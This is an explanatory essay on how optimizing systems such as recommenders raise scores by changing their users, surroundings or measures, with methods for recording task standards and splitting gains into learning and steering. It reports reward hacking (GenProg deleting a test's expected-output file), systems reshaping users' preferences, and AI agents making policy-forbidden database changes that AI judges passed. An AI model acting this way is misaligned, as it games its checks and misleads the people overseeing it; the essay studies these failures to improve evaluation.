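# When an optimizing system changes the task it was built to perform

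## Two ways an optimizer can raise its score

An automated system that works toward a numerical score can raise it by doing its task better, or by changing the people it deals with, its surroundings or the measure itself so that the same skill earns a higher score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the problem with a content recommender, a program that chooses which articles or videos to show each visitor to a site. Suppose its operators score it on how accurately it predicts what visitors will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by showing people things that change their interests or drive some of them away, until the remaining visitors are easier to predict. The paper would consider this cheating in many settings, including news, because "the algorithm changed the task" instead of solving the one its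 designers had in mind.

You can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened. Suppose half of a site's visitors are regulars, whose clicks the recommender predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, and the other half are casual visitors, for whom it manages 60 percent. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. A year later, it is 80 percent. Any of three changes could have produced exactly that figure. Engineers may have improved the model, so that it now gets casual visitors right 70 percent of the time. The model may be no better, but half the casual visitors have left, so regulars now make up two thirds of the audience. Or everyone may have stayed, but after a year of similar headlines the casual visitors click more alike, which raises the old model's accuracy on them to 70 percent.

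An **optimizer** is a system, or a training process together with the system it produces, that selects actions because they raise a score. The definition includes the training process because much of the selection often happens there. The program on the site may just apply fixed numerical settings, which the training process kept because they scored well. The **task standard** is what the people the task is for count as doing it well, whether or not anyone has written it down. The **metric** is the number that stands for the task standard. The **domain** is the people, objects, places and routines the system works with. For a news recommender, the task standard might be something like "help readers find the stories they would want to know about", the metric is click accuracy, and the domain includes the readers and their habits.

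The problem arises because the metric omits part of the designers' standard. In the example, the designers cared how the recommender reached high accuracy, but they specified only the accuracy. Krueger and colleagues describe performance metrics as incomplete specifications, since they define the ends but not the acceptable means. Designers could fix this by specifying how desirable every possible means is, but the researchers consider that intractable in real settings.

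### Predictions that change what they predict

**Performativity** is the influence of a prediction or decision on the thing it is about. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is called performative because saying it performs an apology rather than describing one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning theory. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of the field, gives two everyday cases with opposite effects on the prediction's accuracy. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

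The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, y = R(ŷ), with both quantities between 0 and 1, the graph of R must meet the diagonal y = ŷ somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct. Suppose a candidate would win 78 percent of the vote on a forecast of zero, and loses three points for every ten points of forecast support because complacent supporters stay at home. A forecast of 70 percent then produces a result of 57 percent, while a forecast of 60 percent produces a result of 60 percent.

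The theorem implies that an evaluator cannot treat a predictor's accuracy as evidence that it did not influence the outcome. The forecast of 60 percent is perfectly accurate, and it also moved the vote by 18 points.

In machine learning, the same influence usually shows up in the data. A model learns from a distribution, meaning the frequencies with which different cases occur, and **distributional shift** is a change in those frequencies over time. Much of this shift has causes other than the model, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data encounters snowy roads in winter. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term **auto-induced distributional shift** for changes in the data a system encounters that are caused by the system's own behaviour.

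This shift comes in two kinds, one for each factor of the joint probability P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where x is the user and y is what the user clicks.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), in who uses the system. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The recommender's accuracy may rise as the moderates leave.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), in what the same people do. Exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate later, an instance of what psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and Krueger and colleagues presume that it also raises their interest in such stories.

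In the invented example, the departure of casual visitors was covariate shift and their growing uniformity was concept shift. Both can happen at once, and a count of users would show only the departures. The standard assumption in supervised learning (training a model on examples with known answers) is that every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out both shifts. Perdomo and colleagues point out that practitioners who ignore performativity still run into it, but see it as unwelcome drift in the data and routinely retrain the model. Retraining may well restore the accuracy without anyone asking what caused the drift.

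### What a system can change

Recommenders, which can alter readers' tastes, get most of the attention in this literature. Besides the people it serves, a system can alter the site and routines it works in and the standard or request by which others judge it.

A bank's lending model can change people's circumstances and so help cause some of the defaults it predicts. In an example that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes from the earlier literature, the model predicts a high risk of default for certain customers, the bank charges them more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

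Sites and routines can change even when people's preferences stay the same. After a concert, a navigation app directs hundreds of drivers to a small country road because it predicts that road will be faster than the partly blocked main road. The drivers jam the country road, which makes the app's prediction worse. By contrast, if a warehouse relabels its shelves so that a robot's camera can read them, the robot's success rate will rise, though the robot is no more capable than before.

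An optimizer can raise its score by changing how success is measured. The automatic bug-fixing program GenProg is an old and clear example. A test compared the output of the program under repair with a file of expected output. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. This was an **unearned pass**, a result that counts as success although the agent did not do the task. An optimizer can also change the request. If an assistant talked its user into asking for something simpler, its record of completed requests would look just as good.

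The domain and the metric can overlap. When developers train a system on human ratings, the raters are part of the domain and their approval is the metric. Krueger and colleagues observe that such a system can improve its score by altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Three better-known ideas cover some of this ground, and none of them covers exactly the same cases.

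**Reward hacking** means scoring high on a formal objective without producing the outcome the designers wanted. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In 2016 an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop through three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but the agent didn't change its task. The course, rules and scoring stayed the same, and the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. GenProg both hacked its reward and changed the yardstick when it deleted the file. The navigation app changed its domain, but this wasn't reward hacking because its accuracy went down.

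**Goodhart's law** comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Even a genuine regularity can collapse in this way. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings, because the policy would give them a reason to drop the customs that the correlation depended on.

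Whether a changed task falls under Goodhart's law depends on how widely one reads the law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, read it widely. For them a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands for it, and they distinguish four routes:

- In the regressional variant the metric equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
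- In the extremal variant, selection pushes into unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds.
- In the causal variant, the optimizing party's own intervention breaks the relationship. A planner who places windmills according to a model of wind speed may build so many that they alter the wind.
- In the adversarial variant, other agents with different goals break it.

The regressional variant does not change the domain. An employer who hires the top scorer on a noisy test will tend to be disappointed even if the test and the applicants stay the same. The windmills, by contrast, are a fully changed domain. A recommender that makes its readers more predictable is another example of a changed domain, if its accuracy rises but its usefulness to those readers does not.

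Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They count it as Goodhart's law when a family buys books because a model treats the number of books at home as a sign of a promising student. But they deny that performative prediction is just another name for the law, since the congested road involves no deliberate manipulation. That argument is weaker against Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because the windmill case closely resembles the congested road and involves no manipulation of a measure either. The clearer difference is that a system can change its domain while the metric and the goal keep moving together, without the collapse that Goodhart's law describes. Goodhart's own recent work still concerns manipulation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter, at some cost, the information a prediction model uses about them.

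**Campbell's law**, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social processes it is supposed to monitor. Some police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes did not record complaints until they had solved them. A teacher who alters grades because their pay depends on them would be another case. The law does not cover GenProg, because no social indicator was involved. The recommender fits about half of the law, because the pursuit of clicks distorts the reading habits that the click figures are meant to track, but nobody falsifies the figures.

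### When a changed domain is an improvement

Such change is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the alarm works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen. The alarm has then made its own warnings false and changed the distribution of its data, which is what its buyers wanted. If an evaluator counted only the warnings that ended in a crash as correct, an alarm that every driver ignored would score highest.

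Some American school districts similarly predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on those students, hoping to prove the forecast wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performativity, uses the term "appraisal view" for the position that such effects can be positive.

The same mechanism can do serious harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, whose risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their treatment because of the prediction would remove the cause of the good outcomes. The change in the alarm's data serves the goal of fewer collisions, but the change in the hospital's data defeats the goal of keeping patients alive. Whether a change is good or bad depends on whether it serves the goal, not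 on how large it is.

Krueger and colleagues are concerned with systems that gain from changing people. They do not want to prevent readers from changing their minds in response to good arguments and new evidence, so it would not make sense to require a system to leave people exactly as it found them.

### The evaluator's question

The argument does not require the recommender to scheme against its readers. In Krueger and colleagues' usage, an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive therefore depends on the score and the surroundings, whatever goes on inside the system. If a training process selects the highest-scoring version of a recommender, and that version happens to drive off unpredictable readers, the process will keep it even if nothing in the recommender represents readers or their leaving.

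A **hidden incentive** is a way of scoring higher that the learning algorithm, as its designers have set it up, does not learn to use. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the current click may never learn to make its audience more predictable, even if that would earn it more clicks next month. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method could lead a system to act on such incentives even when the metric stayed the same. Good behaviour under one training method is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under another.

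Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to raise a score learning and steering. The **learning gain** is the part of an improvement that would remain if the domain had not changed, and the **steering gain** is the part that comes from the system changing the domain. When a score rises, the evaluator has to ask how much it would have risen with the same people, site and measure, and whether the people the task is for would accept whatever produced the rest.

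## Recording the task standard before deployment

To show that a task standard has changed, an evaluator needs a dated record of it from before deployment and another from later, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the earlier standard from memory. Suppose a news site deploys a recommender, and editors' and readers' idea of a good recommendation shifts toward whatever the system delivers. An evaluator who asks them a year later will hear the new standard, and the system will seem to meet it. The site's logs will show how many people clicked on each story, but not what editors and readers originally meant by a good recommendation.

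American law schools went through a change of this kind. *Engines of Anxiety*, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes what happened after *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen summarizes their findings in *Value Capture* (2024). Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on academic research, others on corporate law, and others on serving their local communities. The ranking depended mostly on the grades and admission test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that kept a mission the formula didn't measure fell in the ranking, and then quickly lost donations and applicants' interest. Most schools gave up their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the formula.

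This is good evidence that a published measure changed what the schools did, but weaker evidence about what their administrators believed. As Nguyen points out, the administrators would have had to respond to the rankings even if their values had stayed the same. The applicants are better evidence of changed values, since most of those in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Nguyen's other example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments came to care a great deal about their rank although no concrete reward depended on it. The committee behind the index had published it with a long report on how crude it was, but readers largely ignored the report. Caveats published with a measure may therefore do little to protect the standard it was meant to represent.

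Nguyen calls the general pattern **value capture**. A person or group adopts a ready-made expression of a value, usually simplified and often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. His examples include newspapers that put clicks ahead of their own judgment of what is newsworthy.

In one variety, **application capture**, people still describe their values in the same words but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. For example, an academic still says they care about truth and understanding but judges each article by its citations. Interviews would not reveal this, because an editor could say both before and after that the site helps readers find stories they would want to know about, even if "would want to know about" now meant "clicked on". The record therefore has to preserve both the wording of the purpose and how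 people applied it to particular cases.

### The entries

Such documents already exist. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "living document" that tracks what a deployed system is optimizing for and the assumptions behind that choice. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), designers fill in the same form before deployment. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), the form has a section on metrics and failure modes, a section on the outside parties the system must answer to, and a log of changes.

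For the narrower job of showing whether a standard has moved, a task record needs seven entries:

- Purpose: what the system is for, in words that the people it serves would recognize, with examples of good and bad results.
- People served: the groups the system is for, including those most likely to leave. Otherwise "our readers" will come to mean whoever is still there.
- Starting conditions: who used the service, how the site or workplace was arranged, and how well the system did with each group. The designers should also save the model and a sample of its data, because a later evaluator may want to run the old model on new cases.
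- Metric: the exact formula, the source of the data, and whatever the designers already know it misses.
- Means that do not count as success: ways in which the score could rise without the system doing its task better. The entry doesn't have to forbid them. Readers are free to leave a site, but the accuracy that their leaving adds is no achievement of the recommender.
- Outcomes that must not worsen: things the system isn't trying to improve but could damage, each with a measurement and a limit.
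- Who may revise the record, and how. If the team whose score depends on the standard can rewrite it alone, the record offers little protection. Old versions have to stay on file.

### Outputs, purposes or permitted means

Designers can describe success by the outputs they want, by the purpose those outputs serve, or by the means the system may use. An experiment with customer-service agents shows how each description can fail. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which AI agents handled airline and retail requests. The agents could change a database and had to follow a written policy.

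Outputs are the easiest to check. The benchmark compares the final database with a correct one. This check gives the same answer every time and leaves the agent free to find a better method, but an agent can still reach the right result in a forbidden way. Im cites an earlier study of the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17 percent of the agents' database changes violated the policy even though the final database was correct.

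A purpose covers cases nobody foresaw. The collision alarm succeeds if its buyers specified fewer crashes, but fails if they specified accurate warnings. But someone has to judge whether the system served the purpose, and a smooth performance can mislead the judge. In 11 of Im's episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy ruled out, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. An AI judge that read the conversations passed at least 10 of the 11, and a stronger AI judge passed 6.

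Simple rules about means can catch such cases, though no list of rules will cover every possible means. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. This worked only because someone had recorded in advance whether each task called for a change. The program would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation, as long as the task called for some change. Stricter rules can also fail correct work. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy document, it caught all 11 violations but also failed most of the episodes that the agents had handled correctly.

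It seems best to record the purpose, the expected outputs and the excluded means, and to decide in advance which takes priority if they conflict. The purpose should take priority, since the outputs matter only because of it. The outputs then serve as evidence of whether the purpose has been met, and a short list of excluded means rules out the shortcuts that the designers can already foresee.

### Whether the metric measures the purpose

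**Construct validity** is the degree to which a number measures what people say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities that no single observable result can define. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Further evidence can decide between them. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and should have little to do with the students' career plans.

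Click accuracy likewise needs no defence as a measure of how well the system predicts clicks, but it may not measure how well the site helps its readers, because it could instead reflect how alike they are. If it does measure help, it should rise and fall with what readers later report about the stories they read, and it shouldn't jump when a group of unpredictable readers leaves. Designers can test the first prediction before launch, and should include the result in the record even if it is disappointing.

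*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory to generative AI by distinguishing four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. This separates two questions that people tend to argue about at once. Readers and editors can debate whether "worth knowing about" has the right definition without statistics, while whether a survey question captures that definition is more technical. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. This is an ongoing problem with an optimizer because the system can change the context, so a survey that worked for last year's readers may not work for the ones who stayed.

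Builders of AI benchmarks often skip these steps. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

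Benchmarks for the newest models have the same gap. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines those that developers used for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation, only two had an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. For the other six, the researchers had to infer it from the tasks. The paper doesn't conclude that any benchmark is invalid, but a reader can't tell whether the tasks cover the intended ability if nobody has said what it is. Similarly, an evaluator who arrives at a news site with no task record has to guess the standard from the system's behaviour.

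Consistent results aren't necessarily correct. When Im's AI judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent of episodes. That disagreement alone doesn't show which of them was wrong, but the human annotators' labels show that the judge was wrong on the forbidden changes.

Sometimes a metric is better than the standard people first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People originally judged it by touch, and they trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with those judgments. But observers agreed more closely about the thermometer's readings than about how hot things felt, and the readings fitted more regular laws, so the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. A gap between the recorded standard and the current one therefore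 does not prove that the task was corrupted. The evaluator still has to check whether the new standard was adopted because evidence supported it, as with the thermometer, or only because it was easier to count.

### What resists writing down

Even the most careful record will leave out some of the standard. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers one explanation in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981). He defines a **practice** as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people achieve goods that belong to that activity. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying are not.

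MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a seven-year-old who wants candy but doesn't want to learn the game. Each week, the child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will later come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands. Cheating would then defeat only the child. Candy is an external good, which the child could get in other ways. The skill and imagination are internal goods, available only through chess or games like it. MacIntyre argues that we can specify internal goods only with examples from the activity, and that people without experience of it are not competent to judge them.

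Journalism isn't one of MacIntyre's examples, but it seems to fit his definition of a practice. If it does, a sentence about "stories worth knowing about" can't fully express the standard, and the record should include front pages that experienced editors have compared, with their reasons. This might let a newsroom pass off its habits as excellence, but MacIntyre allows that standards are open to criticism and that a willing outsider can learn to judge. Since a recommender exists for its readers, some of them should judge the examples too.

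He also holds that practices "never have a goal or goals fixed for all time". For example, painters moved from icons of saints to naturalistic likenesses, and Rembrandt then combined the two. A record of the task standard that nobody could revise would therefore misrepresent a practice whose goals change.

Nguyen's explanation has more to do with institutions. Large organizations need figures that people with little shared background can understand, so they prefer measures that leave out local detail. In an example he takes from the historian Theodore Porter, English land was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. That measure was useful, but converting it to an area required local knowledge. Acres suited distant administrators better because an acre is the same size everywhere, though it doesn't indicate whether a family could live on the land. A company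 that runs forty news sites will prefer clicks for much the same reason.

Nguyen doesn't object to using a simple measure under supervision. Someone who wants to be healthier might aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. The equivalent for a recommender is a scheduled review in which people judge its selections before seeing the click figures.

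### A sample record for a news recommender

This record is for the news site in the earlier example. The figures and limits are invented, and a real newsroom would need to debate them.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help readers find stories they would want to know about, including ones they would not have looked for. Keeping people on the site longer is not a purpose. If the metric and the purpose conflict, the purpose prevails. Attached: 200 pairs of front pages, with the preferences and reasons of six editors and thirty readers. |
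| People served | Everyone who visited in the year before launch, both regulars (eight or more visits a month) and casual visitors (fewer). Those who stop visiting still belong to this group. Advertisers do not. |
| Starting conditions | For four weeks before launch, the model predicted clicks without choosing any stories. It was right 90 percent of the time for regulars and 60 percent for casual visitors, or 75 percent overall, with each group making up half the audience. Readers opened stories from an average of five sections a month. In a survey, 64 percent had learned something worth knowing on their last visit. On file: the model, a sample of the click data, the page layout and the survey questions. |
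| Metric | The percentage of click predictions that prove correct, each month, for each group and overall. It misses regret after clicking and the value of stories that the site never showed. Before launch, accuracy for individual readers had a correlation of only 0.3 with their survey answers, so it is weak evidence of help. |
| Means that do not count as success | Hard-to-predict readers leaving. Clicks growing more alike because the site keeps showing similar stories. Headlines that promise more than the story contains. A new rule for which clicks count. Readers who change their interests because of good arguments or new evidence are not on this list. |
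| Outcomes that must not worsen | At least 70 percent of casual visitors return within six months, as in the year before launch. Readers still open stories from five sections a month on average. The survey figure stays at 64 percent or higher. Readers report no more than 3 percent of stories as misleading. |
| Who may revise | A panel of two editors, two readers drawn by lot and one engineer from outside the recommender team, by four votes out of five. The recommender team may propose changes but not vote. The panel meets every six months and compares new front pages with the attached pairs before it sees any click figures. Every version stays on file with its date and the reasons for the change. |

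## Splitting a gain into better performance and a changed domain

An evaluator who has kept the old model and a sample of its data can estimate how much of a later improvement came from learning and how much from steering. The method comes from performative prediction, a theory founded by Perdomo and colleagues in which the distribution of cases depends on which model is in use.

The symbol θ stands for a model, or more exactly for the numerical settings that define it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z, such as one visitor, one story and whether the visitor clicked. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss over cases from a distribution D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The **distribution map** D(·) assigns to each model the distribution that results from deploying it, so D(θ) describes the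 visitors and clicks that a site ends up with under θ. **Performative risk** is a model's risk on the distribution that it produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice on the right, once as the thing being scored and once as a cause of the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two roles. Let φ be the earlier model. Adding and subtracting Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's risk on the old model's users, gives

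PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

This split is a tautology, so it holds whatever the numbers are. A developer can lower the first term by predicting the existing users better, but the bracketed term falls only if the users change.

The identity accounts for the new model's risk, but an evaluator usually wants to explain the improvement over the old system. Subtracting both sides from the old model's own performative risk, Risk(φ, D(φ)), gives

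PR(φ) − PR(θ) = [Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))]

The first bracket is the learning gain, which compares two models on the same users. The second is the steering gain, which compares one model on two sets of users. Either gain can be negative. For example, a navigation app that sends everyone down the same country road has a negative steering gain.

### A worked example

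The following error rates are invented. "Old users" means the audience and its habits under the old model, and "new users" means the audience and its habits after a year of the new model. Many people may belong to both groups.

| | Old users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| New model | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The site's monitoring would show only that error fell from 0.40 to 0.22, a gain of 0.18. On the old users, the new model reduces error from 0.40 to 0.36, and this 0.04 is the learning gain. The remaining 0.14, from 0.36 to 0.22, is the steering gain, so more than three quarters of the improvement came from a change in the audience.

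If we instead change the users first and keep the old model, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.25, a steering gain of 0.15. Replacing the model then lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.22, a learning gain of 0.03. Each gain differs by 0.01 between the two orders because the new model's advantage is smaller on the new users, who are easy for either model to predict.

The disagreement is trivial here, but it can be large. Suppose, in a second invented case, that the old model has an error rate of 0.40 on both audiences, and the new model has an error rate of 0.45 on the old users and 0.20 on the new ones. Changing the model first gives a learning gain of −0.05 and a steering gain of 0.25. Changing the users first gives a steering gain of zero and a learning gain of 0.20. The same improvement looks like pure steering or pure learning, depending on the order. Neither description is quite right, because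 the new model is worse at the original job and the new audience is easier only for a model that suits it.

An evaluator should therefore report all four error rates. If one split must come first, it should be the one that changes the model first, because the learning gain is meant to be the gain that would remain if the domain had not changed. The other split shows how much the answer depends on the order. Averaging the two splits would give 0.035 and 0.145 in the first example, which does little harm, but in the second it would hide that the new model does worse on the people it was built for.

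To get the missing 0.36, the evaluator runs the new model on saved data from the old period, leaving out any cases the developers used to train it. To get the missing 0.25, the evaluator has the old model make predictions about current users without choosing what they see, since otherwise it would start to change them again. Both steps work for a metric like click prediction, where any model can be scored on any recorded case. They are harder if the metric is the number of clicks on stories the model selects, because the old logs don't record how readers would have responded to stories they weren't offered.

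The split also uses the old system as its baseline. If that system had already driven away half the audience, the calculation won't show the loss. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. For a site's first recommender, the evaluator has to add that case by recording a period with no recommender and using the data from that period in place of D(φ).

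### Why fresh data cannot reveal the steering

Developers commonly check a deployed model by testing it on new data, or by retraining it on new data and seeing whether it improves. Both checks use data that the current model helped to produce, so they cover only the right-hand column of the table.

A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has lower risk on the distribution that the stable model produces. Retraining a stable model on that distribution returns the same model. A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have lower risk once users had reacted to that other model's deployment. A stable model θ minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ)) over all models θ′, with the distribution D(θ) held fixed, while an optimal model minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ′)), where the distribution changes with θ′.

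A coin-tossing example, simplified from one by Perdomo and colleagues, shows how much the two can differ. A coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast for heads is 50 percent, and each ten points added to the forecast raises the true chance by two points. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. A forecaster who starts at 50 percent and keeps retraining will observe 70 percent heads and forecast 70, then observe 74 and forecast 74, then observe 74.8, and so on toward 75. The stable point is 75 percent, where the forecast matches the true chance and the average loss is 0.1875.

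The optimal forecast is 83.3 percent. The coin then lands heads only 76.7 percent of the time, so the forecast is too high, yet the average loss falls to 0.1833. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss slightly more than the forecast's error increases it. Fresh data would count against this forecast and confirm the one with the higher loss.

The stable forecast also changes the coin's odds. Its loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a predecessor that always forecast 50 percent. On the predecessor's coin, which lands heads 70 percent of the time, its loss would have been 0.2125. The learning gain is therefore 0.0375 and the steering gain is 0.025, or two fifths of the total. A test on a million new tosses would show that the forecast is perfectly calibrated but would not reveal the steering.

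*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to people whose views seem reasonable because everyone around them agrees, and proves that a stable model can be the worst available. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that retraining converges to a stable point if users' reactions are weak enough that ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. In the paper's example, the stable point has the highest performative risk of any model whenever ε > γ/(2β). When ε is between the two thresholds, retraining in this example converges to the worst model, even though every step improves performance on the latest data.

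Stable points don't always exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest data will alternate between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. Such abrupt changes in outcome are realistic, since schools and hospitals often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. The result covers any learning method with **no regret**, meaning that over time its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, measured on the data that arrived. If the operator picks at random among the models such a method has produced, the mixture is close to stable, however users respond. In the example above, a forecaster who averages all past outcomes instead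 of using only the latest will hover around one half.

Farina and Perdomo present this as good news, because it explains why ordinary training methods tend not to set off runaway feedback. But it also makes evaluation harder. Common methods such as gradient descent can produce systems that look optimal in hindsight whether they have steered their users a great deal or not at all, so looking optimal is poor evidence of how much steering occurred. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a related result for predictors that shape their data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictors are valuable, which their accuracy alone does not settle.

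Optimality would be more informative than stability, but it is much harder to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can verify that a model is stable with data from its own deployment, whereas verifying that it is optimal requires knowing how users would react to every alternative. An optimal model also might not be a good one. The best forecast for the coin benefited from its own influence, and a recommender with the lowest possible error might be the one that steers its audience the most. However, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that an operator's performative power, the largest average change it can cause in people's outcomes, limits how much it can gain from steering.

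### Change that would have come anyway

So far we have attributed every change in the example's audience to the new model, but readers also change because of elections, school holidays and rival sites.

Standard monitoring doesn't distinguish changes that the system caused from changes with other causes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested two popular drift detectors on simulated data in which predictions made similar cases more common. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises, missed the effect in every scenario because this kind of feedback can leave the error rate unchanged or even lower it. ADWIN monitors the data themselves for changes. It detected all but the weakest effects when paired with a model that caused them, but it would have raised the same alarm for drift from any other source.

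Gower-Winter and colleagues' own method replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, which it reverses at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the pattern favours them, the predictions must be having an effect. The false alarm rate ranged from zero to 20 percent, and the method failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 percent of cases were fraudulent. They tested it only on simulated effects because they knew of no real dataset with a confirmed one. They also found that the test has to be run early. Once a system has brought its users to a stable state, the data stop changing and the method can no longer detect the effect, although the users are still different from how they were.

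Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of change into one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

At time t, a share α_t of the cases comes from P_t, a distribution that changes over time independently of the model. The rest come from a distribution that depends on the deployed model. If α_t is 0, the formula reduces to the original theory. If α_t is 1, all drift has outside causes.

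The formula shows why a comparison made at one time is better than a comparison between two years. Suppose the site keeps the old model for a random part of its audience. At the end of the year, both parts contain the same outside component, α_t · P_t, which cancels when one subtracts one group's distribution from the other's. What remains is (1 − α_t) times the difference between D(θ) and D(φ), and this is due to the models alone. Writing 0 for the start of the year and 1 for the end, the whole improvement then has three parts:

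- Outside change: Risk(φ, D₀(φ)) − Risk(φ, D₁(φ))
- Learning gain: Risk(φ, D₁(φ)) − Risk(θ, D₁(φ))
- Steering gain: Risk(θ, D₁(φ)) − Risk(θ, D₁(θ))

To continue the invented example, suppose that after a year the old model's error rate among the visitors who kept it has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35, and that the new model would have an error rate of 0.31 on those same visitors. The outside change is then 0.05, the learning gain is 0.04 and the steering gain is 0.09, which add up to the same 0.18. In the earlier calculation, steering accounted for 0.14, but 0.05 of that would have happened anyway.

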